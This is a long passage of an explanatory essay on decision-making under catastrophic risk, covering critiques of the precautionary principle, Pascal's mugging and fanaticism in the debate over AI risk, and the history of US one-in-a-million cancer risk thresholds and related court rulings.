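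Stefánsson then rebuilt the argument on a weaker assumption. He assumes only that better prospects in other respects can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe, without having to balance it exactly. For example, he argues that most people support research on artificial intelligence for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses, even though it plausibly raises the likelihood of a catastrophe. Someone who rejects the assumption has to refuse every non-negligible increase in that likelihood, however large the benefit.

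Supporters who accept some trades need a proviso that keeps the principle from blocking all of them. One proviso is to ignore small *differences* in risk. Suppose that only a difference of at least half a percentage point counts, and compare three policies:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0% | Modest |
| Y | 1.4% | Large |
| Z | 1.8% | Very large |

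The step from X to Y is too small to trigger the principle, so the extra benefits can make Y at least as good as X. Likewise, Z can be at least as good as Y. But X and Z differ by 0.8 points, so the principle requires us to prefer X to Z. These preferences violate transitivity, which requires Z to be at least as good as X if Z is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as X. The numbers are only for illustration, since Stefánsson's proof uses rankings of likelihood.

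The other proviso sets a *threshold* below which a catastrophic risk is acceptable. It is compatible with transitivity but breaks a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, an option should be at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in every respect and the respects do not affect each other. Suppose the threshold is 1% and each of two useful farm chemicals independently carries a 0.6% risk of catastrophe. A regulator who looks at them separately would approve both. Together they carry a risk of almost 1.2%, so the regulator should not approve the pair.

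Stefánsson accepts that this is less serious than intransitive preferences, but it is still a considerable practical problem. To apply the rule safely, a regulator would have to consider together all the chemicals that anyone will ever submit for approval. The regulator could instead give each chemical a share of the total allowed risk, but would then have to forecast how many chemicals will be submitted.

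None of this applies to people who cannot compare likelihoods at all, although Stefánsson thinks such complete ignorance is very rare. It also doesn't force anyone to abandon the principle. Steel responds by accepting that supporters must instead reject some conditions of standard decision theory.

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021), and later Steel and Bartha (2023), reject all trade-offs involving catastrophes. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes their proposal, which works like alphabetical order. We choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. This rule is coherent and satisfies transitivity.

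The weakness of the lexical rule is that any difference in the probability of catastrophe outweighs everything else. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler argued that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks Rössler was almost certainly wrong, but that his arguments should have raised people's credence in the disaster at least slightly. Under the lexical rule, that slight increase would have been enough to stop the project, whatever its benefits.

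A cutoff that lets people ignore very small probabilities would allow the collider to run, but one more dissenting professor could raise people's credence in a catastrophe just above the cutoff and rule the collider out. A vague cutoff avoids that sudden jump, but Stefánsson shows that a series of small steps can then lead people to choose in circles or leave them with no permissible choice. The same three problems arise when the definition of a catastrophe depends on a number, such as how many patients need intensive care.

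Bartha and his co-authors defend the rule on practical grounds. They argue that when probabilities are too uncertain for an exact calculation, a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may give better results. Stefánsson agrees that people may often be justified in using it. The defense is convincing when one option is clearly safer, as when a cheap substitute exists for a dangerous chemical. It is much weaker for speculative dangers, because the decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is smaller, and nobody can estimate them that precisely.

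### Weak evidence and far-fetched risks

Many supporters of the principle combine it with a de minimis threshold, a level of probability below which a risk is too small to need attention. Without one, even far-fetched dangers would trigger precautions. Carter and Peterson argue that the two ideas are hard to combine, because weak evidence affects them in opposite ways.

Suppose that an expert puts the probability that a food additive causes cancer at 1 in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is right. A threshold applied to the estimate alone would let everyone ignore the additive, although the true risk could be much higher. Multiplying the two figures to get 1 in 100 billion is worse, because it makes the additive appear safer the less the expert knows.

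The alternative is to set two thresholds, one for the size of the risk and another for confidence in the estimate. Carter and Peterson object that this creates arbitrary jumps. A risk just under the first threshold could count as negligible, while a risk a thousand times smaller would not, because confidence in the estimate falls slightly short of the second threshold.

The multiplication is a mistake, however, and avoiding it removes much of the puzzle. The product of the two figures covers only the case in which the expert is right. A full calculation adds the 99% chance that the expert is wrong, multiplied by the risk in that case. If that risk is 1 in a million, the total is

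0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00000099,

or about 1 in a million. This is roughly a thousand times the expert's figure, so doubt about the estimate now increases the risk, as it should. The remaining difficulty is to find a reasonable figure for the case in which the expert is wrong. Where the science is poor, people may disagree about it by many orders of magnitude.

Carter and Peterson also ask whether worse harms should need less evidence. If the standard is the same for all harms, the principle gives catastrophes no special treatment, but if it falls as the harm gets worse, somebody must decide how bad the harm is. In 2012, the sighting of a spider that people had believed extinct halted a $15 million highway project in Texas for several weeks, and environmentalists and builders disagreed profoundly about how much the spider's extinction would matter. People should disagree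 much less about how bad it would be for most of humanity to die. A sliding standard is therefore easier to defend for global catastrophes than for most environmental disputes, but it still needs a lower limit, because otherwise a large enough imagined disaster would need no evidence at all.

### Which versions offer a test?

The Rio and Wingspread versions apply once there is a threat, but they leave open how to tell a threat from a bare possibility. Gardiner's realistic outcomes and Taleb's suspected risks leave the same question open. The Commission's "reasonable grounds" come closer to an answer, because they must come from a scientific evaluation. The lexical rule requires no such grounds, since any extra probability of catastrophe is enough.

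A warning can fail either the test in the Pfizer judgment or Steel's plausible mechanism test, but the results can differ for technologies that nobody has built. A warning about grey goo would probably fail the court's test, because no such machine exists to collect data on. It has a better chance of passing Steel's, because engineers have described what such a machine would need.

Neither test measures how probable the harm is or how much a precaution would reduce it. The Commission's comparison of costs and benefits requires at least a rough judgment of both. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the probability may be tiny and the loss enormous. In that case, it is unclear whether multiplying the two is a sensible way to decide.

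## When is a warning about catastrophe a Pascal's mugging?

If nothing limits the size of the stakes, expected value can favor almost any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. Philosophers study this problem through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no weapon and no evidence persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous reward. Critics often say that warnings about AI rely on the same reasoning. Judging that charge requires knowing what is wrong with the mugger's argument, and philosophers still disagree about that.

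### From the wager to the mugging

In the 17th century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably does not exist. Believers give up some worldly pleasures, but if God exists, they gain an eternity of happiness. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so the expected benefit exceeds any finite loss.

The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that Pascal considered only one god. Other gods might reward the followers of other religions, or only atheists. Pleasing any of them would also have infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over another. Hansson's test of alternative effects defeats the wager in the same way, because a rival outcome is just as urgent and nobody can show that it is less plausible.

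In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) that contains 7.6 trillion threes.

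Yudkowsky argued that one standard way of assigning probabilities does not make extravagant threats improbable enough to offset their size. In a formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves its initial probability. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, and adding another arrow takes only a few more bits. The number of threatened victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI designed to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He had no solution, but he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

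The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with smaller numbers in a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to give Pascal 100 livres tomorrow in exchange for the 10 in his wallet now. Pascal refuses because he sees only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word. The mugger then raises the offer to 20,000 livres, which is 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal refuses again because he thinks this man is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

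So far Pascal has defended himself well. But the mugger now claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be a fair bet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is

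1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days,

at a cost of one. He believes in maximizing expected value and counts every happy day equally, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to name a single probability before he knew what the mugger would promise. The mugger could then raise the payoff at will, while Pascal had no evidence for the probability. If Pascal had answered 1 in 10 septillion, the mugger would have added nine zeros to his offer. By contrast, when an insurer covers a house against a rare flood, the value of the house limits the payout and rainfall records support the probability.

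### Should the probability fall as the stakes rise?

Pascal's earlier defense suggests a general rule. Let *n* be the number of happy days in the promise, and suppose the probability of receiving them is never more than *c*/*n*, where *c* is some fixed number. The expected gain is then at most

*n* × *c*/*n* = *c*,

and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. A slower fall is not enough. If the probability only halves each time the promise grows tenfold, the expected gain still grows fivefold.

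The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for such a steep fall, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". Very few people can decide the fate of *n* others, so the chance that you are one of them should be roughly 1 in *n*. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might make people dismiss a claim that had become probable enough to take seriously. An astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for Earth may be able to save 8 billion people, and good photographs can be strong enough evidence to outweigh a penalty of 1 in 8 billion. But if the penalty were 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3, no evidence anyone could gather in a lifetime would outweigh it.

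Yudkowsky had also considered a penalty on hypotheses that require a lot of computation. He called it a hack and doubted that it was true. The penalty would favor the theory that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take less computation than real galaxies.

One can also answer the mugger as critics answered Pascal, by pointing out that another magician might reward people who keep their wallets. If nobody can tell which magician is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. However, the mugger has promised a reward, and his promise may be very weak evidence that he will deliver it. If so, the two probabilities differ slightly, and when the stakes have no limit, a slight difference outweighs everything else in the calculation.

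### The devil's bargain

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing to give up anything valuable for a tiny chance of something better is harder to defend than it looks, though most people would refuse.

In their story, you are on your deathbed and there is no afterlife. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept. He then offers a hundred years, with a probability 0.1% lower, and keeps making offers like this.

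| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1 followed by 5,000 zeros | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the reward by ten and hardly changes the risk. But after 50,000 trades, you have swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

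The numbers in the story don't matter. Suppose that a slight loss of probability can always be made up by a large enough increase in the payoff. Starting from any sure good, we can then build a chain of trades, each better than the last, that ends at a probability as small as we like. If preferences are transitive, the end of the chain is better than the beginning. This leaves three options:

- *Recklessness*: accept the result. Any sure good, however large, is worth giving up for a chance as tiny as you like of something good enough.
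- *Timidity*: refuse one of the trades. At some point, a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however enormous.
- *Non-transitivity*: approve of every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, which has a large literature of its own. One obvious practical problem is that you can lose money for nothing. If you prefer each ticket to the one before, but prefer the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge you a small fee for every swap until you hold the first ticket again.

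Recklessness creates problems beyond the mugging. A reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager. Even someone who gives reckless moral theories very little credence has to act recklessly if they handle uncertainty about which moral theory is right by maximizing expected utility.

### Bounded value and its price

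The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that a life of *n* extra years is worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone who maximizes expected value would then accept the devil's first six offers and stop, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. The seventh trade would raise the value of the prize by only 0.09%, too little to make up for a 0.1% loss of probability. A ceiling also defeats Bostrom's mugger. If no reward can be worth more than a trillion happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of it is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day.

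A limit on the value of one person's extra years is fairly plausible, but a limit on the value of saving lives is much less so. If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people depends on how close the world already is to that limit. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a great improvement in the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could then be trivial, just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago. A limit on how bad things can be is worse still, because it implies that further years of misery eventually hardly matter. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that if the value of a world is the sum of the value in it, theories that bound value can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some.

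Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity in general. A raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A new design would save 10,000 instead, but 1% of the time it would fail and save only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the number of lives the machine saves is a 1 followed by 1,003 zeros when it works and zero when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%, and a timid person may have to say that no number of extra lives could make up for that. But then at least one of the changes was not an improvement, even though each made the likely result ten times better and the unlikely one only a single life worse.

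### A defense of recklessness

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) begins with a choice between two charities. A donation of $2,000 to the first would certainly save one person from malaria. The second would use the same sum to pay for speculative research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is the better choice, and that one can reach this conclusion without accepting expected value theory.

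He distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason not to ignore a 1% risk, but a weaker reason to act on a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because people who handle small probabilities badly may also be bad at assigning them.

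Wilkinson's other arguments concern consistency. Someone might give up saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough others, but refuse to give up saving a thousand lives for such a chance, however many others it might save. Multiplying the numbers of lives in the first choice by a thousand gives a choice with the same structure, yet this person's preference reverses. They could avoid the reversal by refusing the long shot however small the sure benefit is. But he shows that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, they would then have to judge that no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

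People who reject fanaticism may also have to accept that what they should do can depend on events they cannot affect. For example, whether a donor should take a gamble could depend on how good people's lives were in ancient Egypt, so the donor might need to research that before deciding.

These arguments are serious, but most of their force depends on assuming that the value of lives adds up without limit. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible versions of the moderate view, while others raise problems that fanatics face too. Even a fanatic need not pay the mugger, because fanaticism implies only that some payoff is large enough to justify acting on a given probability. It does not establish what that probability is, or that paying raises the chance of the payoff more than refusing does.

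### Small changes to ordinary probabilities

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong kind of choice. In the mugging, the good outcome is impossible unless Pascal pays. Real decisions are rarely like that. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) explains that a candidate already has a fair chance of winning before you vote, and humanity already has a fair chance of surviving before you act to protect it, so your action changes a middling probability very slightly.

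Tarsney proves that a rule that always prefers a definite improvement to a sufficiently small shift of this kind leads to trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, each worth 1,001 units, and a person ignores any change that affects only 1 future in 1,000. This person accepts a deal that adds 1 unit to every future but takes 1,001 units from future number 1. They accept the same deal for future number 2, and so on through all 1,000. By the end, every future has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so a series of deals that each looked sensible has reduced a certain 1,001 units to a certain 1,000.

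The objection is weaker because the cycle is so long. Someone who ignores only differences below 1 in 10¹⁵ would need 10¹⁵ steps to lose out this way. Tarsney still thinks the result is a good reason to reject the rule.

A ceiling on value does not provide the rule either. Someone might believe that value is bounded, that the risk of extinction is low, and that the future will otherwise be excellent. In most of the futures they expect, the world is already close to the ceiling, so saving one more life adds almost nothing, while preventing extinction adds a great deal. They may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to a sure benefit, just as a believer in unlimited value would.

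In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If that is right, decision theory alone won't settle whether to act on a warning that rests on a minute probability. The dispute over AI is partly about whether the warnings depend on such probabilities at all.

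### Do warnings about AI depend on astronomical stakes?

Some arguments for reducing the risk of human extinction resemble Pascal's mugging. Bostrom has estimated that a future civilization spread across the stars could support at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) turns this reasoning into a new mugging. The mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, and on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than on magic.

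The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly criticize the case for prioritizing AI risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that if extinction counts as unfathomably bad because it rules out all future lives, preventing it will always be everyone's top priority. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and say it has strongly influenced people who work on AI safety.

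However, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the conclusion does not need astronomical stakes. With billions of living people at risk, they write, even a 1% chance of catastrophe would imply drastic policies, such as spending far more on prevention or stopping AI development. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. But they dispute that anyone has good grounds for the 1% figure.

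For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer Ozy Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a tiny probability and then argued that the size of the future made it matter. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison, and people reason about chances of that size all the time. Brennan does criticize anyone who would devote their life to a 1 in 1 sextillion chance of improving the distant future, since nobody can estimate that chance or rule out equally unlikely harms.

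People also take precautions against much smaller risks without regarding them as Pascal's muggings. Pilots rehearse for engine failure, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight and a failure hardly ever causes a fatal crash. Astronomers search the sky for asteroids more than 10 kilometers wide, although one hits the Earth only about once every 150 million years, a risk of roughly 1 in 1.5 million per century. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a principle that rules out efforts to protect the long-term future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to put such efforts above everything else if their chance of success were 1 in a quadrillion.

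Surveys may or may not justify a figure like 10%. But if the probability is anywhere near that, the catastrophe itself is not so improbable as the outcomes in a Pascal's mugging.

### Whose action makes the difference?

A warning about a likely catastrophe can still be a Pascal's mugging if the proposed action is very unlikely to prevent it. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in return for your wallet. The offer is a mugging because paying has a negligible chance of preventing the impact. In response to Brennan's essay, a reader who works in AI safety objected that even if the risk is substantial, a typical person's influence on it may be vanishingly small.

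In reply to such objections, Yudkowsky has argued that each extra dollar or hour of work adds only a small chance of success to any large project that either succeeds or fails. He thinks such work resembles Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability. This condition matters most for pessimists. Someone who puts the risk at 99% because they think no safeguard is likely to work may have a weaker case for funding safeguards than someone who puts it at 10% and thinks half of it is avoidable.

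In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) suggests that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. She assumes that the risk over the next century is only 0.1% and that the money would remove a hundredth of it, and she considers the estimate conservative. The table compares this with three other actions, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now.

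| Action | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A government's rules remove a tenth of the 0.1% risk | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| The billion-dollar program removes a hundredth of it | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| One of 500 people in the program contributes an equal share | 1 in 50 million | 164 |
| Bostrom's mugger saves everyone by magic | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 |

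If only the present population counts and each life is valued at 10 million dollars, the mugger's offer is worth about 8 dollars, and he can no longer make up for his lack of credibility by promising more. A useful test for any warning is whether the case for acting on it still holds without the trillions of possible future people. On Kosonen's assumptions, the case for the billion-dollar program easily holds. The program would break even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 82 million, and it achieves about 800 times that reduction.

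The employee's chance of making the difference is far smaller than the program's, but so is the cost. Each of the 500 shares costs 2 million dollars, and the ratio of benefit to cost is the same as for the whole program. Voters are in a similar position, and few people would call them victims of Pascal's mugging. In a close election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is very roughly 1 in 10 million. If the better candidate would make each of the country's 15 million residents 1,000 dollars better off, a vote for that candidate has an expected value of about 1,500 dollars to the residents combined.

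Kosonen uses a different case to show why people should not dismiss every small contribution. An asteroid is approaching, and there are many cheap defenses, each of which will probably fail. If there were 10,000 independent interceptors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, launching them all would have a more than 99.99% chance of stopping the asteroid. But if everyone ignored chances of 1 in 1,000, nobody would launch one.

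Some people reasonably object that individuals do not control what others do and should care only about the difference their own action makes. This objection supports comparing the employee's 1 in 50 million chance with other uses of the same effort, but not rounding it down to zero. The comparison does not automatically favor AI safety. Kosonen estimates that 10,000 dollars given to a leading malaria charity saves about 2.5 lives, so 2 million dollars would save about 500. If only people alive today count, that is about three times as many as the employee saves in expectation.

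Counting future lives can reverse this result, and far fewer than 10⁵² are needed. Kosonen calculates that a donation to AI safety beats one to the malaria charity if humanity lasts another 265 years with a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, which comes to about 36 billion lives. She concludes that the case for protecting the far future holds even if people ignore tiny probabilities altogether. She also thinks it would be overconfident to treat the chance of humanity settling space as negligible, and including that chance makes the expected number of future lives far larger.

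A more important problem with the comparison to voting is that election results and opinion polls provide evidence of how often one vote could matter, while no comparable record shows that a billion dollars of AI safety work removes a hundredth of the risk. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Kosonen's estimate is right, and the program otherwise achieves nothing, the expected reduction in risk falls to 1 in 100 million and the program no longer breaks even. Choosing among many such projects makes overestimation more likely, as Brennan notes, because the project that looks best is often the one whose supporters have made the largest errors in its favor.

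Voting for a candidate also cannot lower that candidate's count, but trying to make AI safer might increase the danger. For instance, safety research could help developers build more powerful systems sooner, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably raise the risk. Supporters of a particular project therefore need evidence that it would do more good than harm, which Pascal never asked the mugger to provide.

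## Where do regulators stop worrying about a risk?

Regulators face more small risks than they can study, so many use a de minimis threshold to decide which ones to leave alone. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The best-known threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer over a lifetime.

Interest in such cutoffs grew as chemists learned to detect contaminants at a few parts per billion or per trillion. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, which draws on a 1984 paper by C. Whipple, explains that regulators had previously ignored such traces because nobody could detect them. Once the traces were detectable, regulators needed a way to set priorities, and companies wanted to know in advance what agencies would not regulate.

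### From zero to one in a million

In 1958 Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress extended this rule, known as the Delaney clause after Representative James Delaney of New York, to colorings in 1960. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, argued that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, which made zero seem the only defensible limit. The FDA had at first considered the clause redundant because the same law already required additives to be safe (Turner 1998, *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*).

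A limit of zero is hard to enforce because every test misses amounts below some level, so an inspector can report only that a test found nothing. Aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that molds produce on peanuts, is an example. The FDA based its limit on the smallest amount that chemists could reliably detect. "Safety was in the hands of analytical chemists," writes Joseph Rodricks, who joined the agency as a scientist in 1965, in his memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019). A strong carcinogen could remain in food at higher levels than a weak one if the test for it was less sensitive.

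A "no detectable level" rule for carcinogens gets stricter as tests improve. By 1972 chemists could detect aflatoxin at a tenth of the level the FDA allowed, and a limit that low would have ruled out much of the peanut crop. Mantel, Bohidar and colleagues warned in *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* that such a rule can endanger the public when tests are weak and become far too strict when they are sensitive.

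Mantel and Bryan (1961), two scientists at the National Cancer Institute, argued in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that experiments can never demonstrate absolute safety, so regulators should choose a risk small enough to count as "virtual safety". They used 1 in 100 million, a figure they called arbitrary.

No experiment could confirm a risk that low. If a dose gives each mouse a probability *p* of developing a tumor, the chance that *n* mice all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Mantel and Bryan wanted 99% assurance, so they looked for the highest risk that would still produce a clean result 1% of the time:

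(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01.

If none of 100 mice develops a tumor, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%. With 1,000 mice, it could be as high as 0.46%. Showing directly that the risk was below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumor-free mice.

Mantel and Bryan therefore extrapolated from higher doses. They converted each risk into a position on a bell curve and assumed that every tenfold cut in the dose would move the risk down by at least one standard deviation. A risk of 4.5% lies about 1.7 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies about 5.6 below. The difference is 3.9, so the safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10³·⁹, or about 8,300. Their assumption was cautious, since most poisons lose their effect faster as the dose falls, but nobody could check it at very low doses.

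The FDA took up the idea in the 1970s because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle. Congress had by then relaxed the Delaney clause to allow carcinogenic animal drugs that left "no residue" in food. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, proposed treating a dose as safe if it carried a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million, and the agency wrote this into a rule in 1977. Two years later it ended the use of DES in livestock, partly because residues in meat exceeded the new level. Rodricks, who worked on the rule, calls one in a million a policy choice, not a scientific one.

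A risk threshold does not by itself show how strict a regulator is, because the safe dose also depends on how risk is extrapolated to low doses. The FDA's threshold of one in a million was a hundred times higher than Mantel and Bryan's, but the agency also replaced their extrapolation method, which studies had shown could underestimate the risk at low doses. It assumed instead that risk falls in proportion to dose. On that assumption, getting from 4.5% to 1 in a million means dividing the dose by 45,000, so the new safe dose for the same mice would be about five times lower than Mantel and Bryan's.

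### A cutoff for untested chemicals

Traces of so many chemicals migrate from packaging into food that testing them all would have been a huge task. In 1967 the toxicologist John Frawley reviewed long-term feeding studies of 220 chemicals and found that hardly any, apart from pesticides and heavy metals, did harm below 10 parts per million of the diet. He divided that level by a safety factor of 100 and proposed that regulators accept other packaging chemicals below 0.1 parts per million without testing.

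In 1995 the FDA adopted a threshold 200 times lower, at 0.5 parts per billion. *Low Dietary Exposure*, an article on packaging law, explains the choice. The FDA focused on cancer because carcinogens generally affect animals at lower doses than other poisons do. It used data on hundreds of known carcinogens to estimate the risk if an untested chemical turned out to cause cancer. At 50 parts per trillion of the diet, there was an 85% chance that the added cancer risk would be below 1 in a million. The FDA first proposed that level, but then chose one ten times higher as a compromise between caution and practicality. The threshold does not apply to known carcinogens or to chemicals whose structure suggests that they may cause cancer.

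This threshold comes closest of these to dealing with an unknown danger. It works without data on the chemical itself because the FDA had a good reference class of other chemicals.

### What the courts allowed

American courts have both required regulators to ignore small risks and forbidden them to, depending on the wording of the law.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, and OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to reduce exposure as far as feasible. Rodricks recalls that Eula Bingham, the head of OSHA, worried that the new methods of estimating risk would undermine this policy.

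The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in 1980. Its lead opinion, which fewer than half of the justices joined in full, found that the "mere possibility" that some employee might face some risk of cancer did not justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars. OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

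According to the opinion, a 1 in a billion risk of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapors significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and the opinion left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them.

OSHA lost the benzene case because it had relied on a general policy about carcinogens instead of making a finding about benzene. The justices did not find that the risk was small. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to a risk of at most 1 in 2,000, half the risk in the gasoline example. In 1987 OSHA set the same limit again, this time with an assessment of the risk.

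The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The FDA had approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel estimated the lifetime risk to people at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The FDA argued that it could disregard any risk below 1 in a million, despite the Delaney clause. Hutt, who had proposed that threshold when he worked for the agency, now represented the cosmetics industry.

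The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that a person would run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days. Spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington, D.C., would carry the same risk, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation. But the judges ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause allowed no exception. Congress had given the FDA discretion over every other kind of hazard and had deliberately withheld it for carcinogens.

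The court thought the clause might even make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a 1 in 20 million risk might switch to one that was poisonous in some other way and carried a 1 in 10 million risk. The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Justice Department opposed the request in its brief in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the justices declined.

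In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. Turner explains that the new law required a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a committee interpreted in its report as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than 1 in a million. The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of the coloring Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines because high doses cause cancer in male rats, though it stated that the mechanism does not occur in humans. The agency cited the clause again in November 2026 when it withdrew approval for certain uses of three solvents in food colorings, according to *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026).

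### One in a million of what?

Other fields also use cutoffs. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in *Why De Minimis?* (2007), groups cancer thresholds with the 100-year flood and the 475-year earthquake because all make a decision depend on whether a probability exceeds some low level. He doubts that fully rational policymakers would need any of them. The one-in-a-million level still has defenders, including Shrader-Frechette (2024), who thinks research by Finkel and Johnson on how people judge the size of risks supports it.

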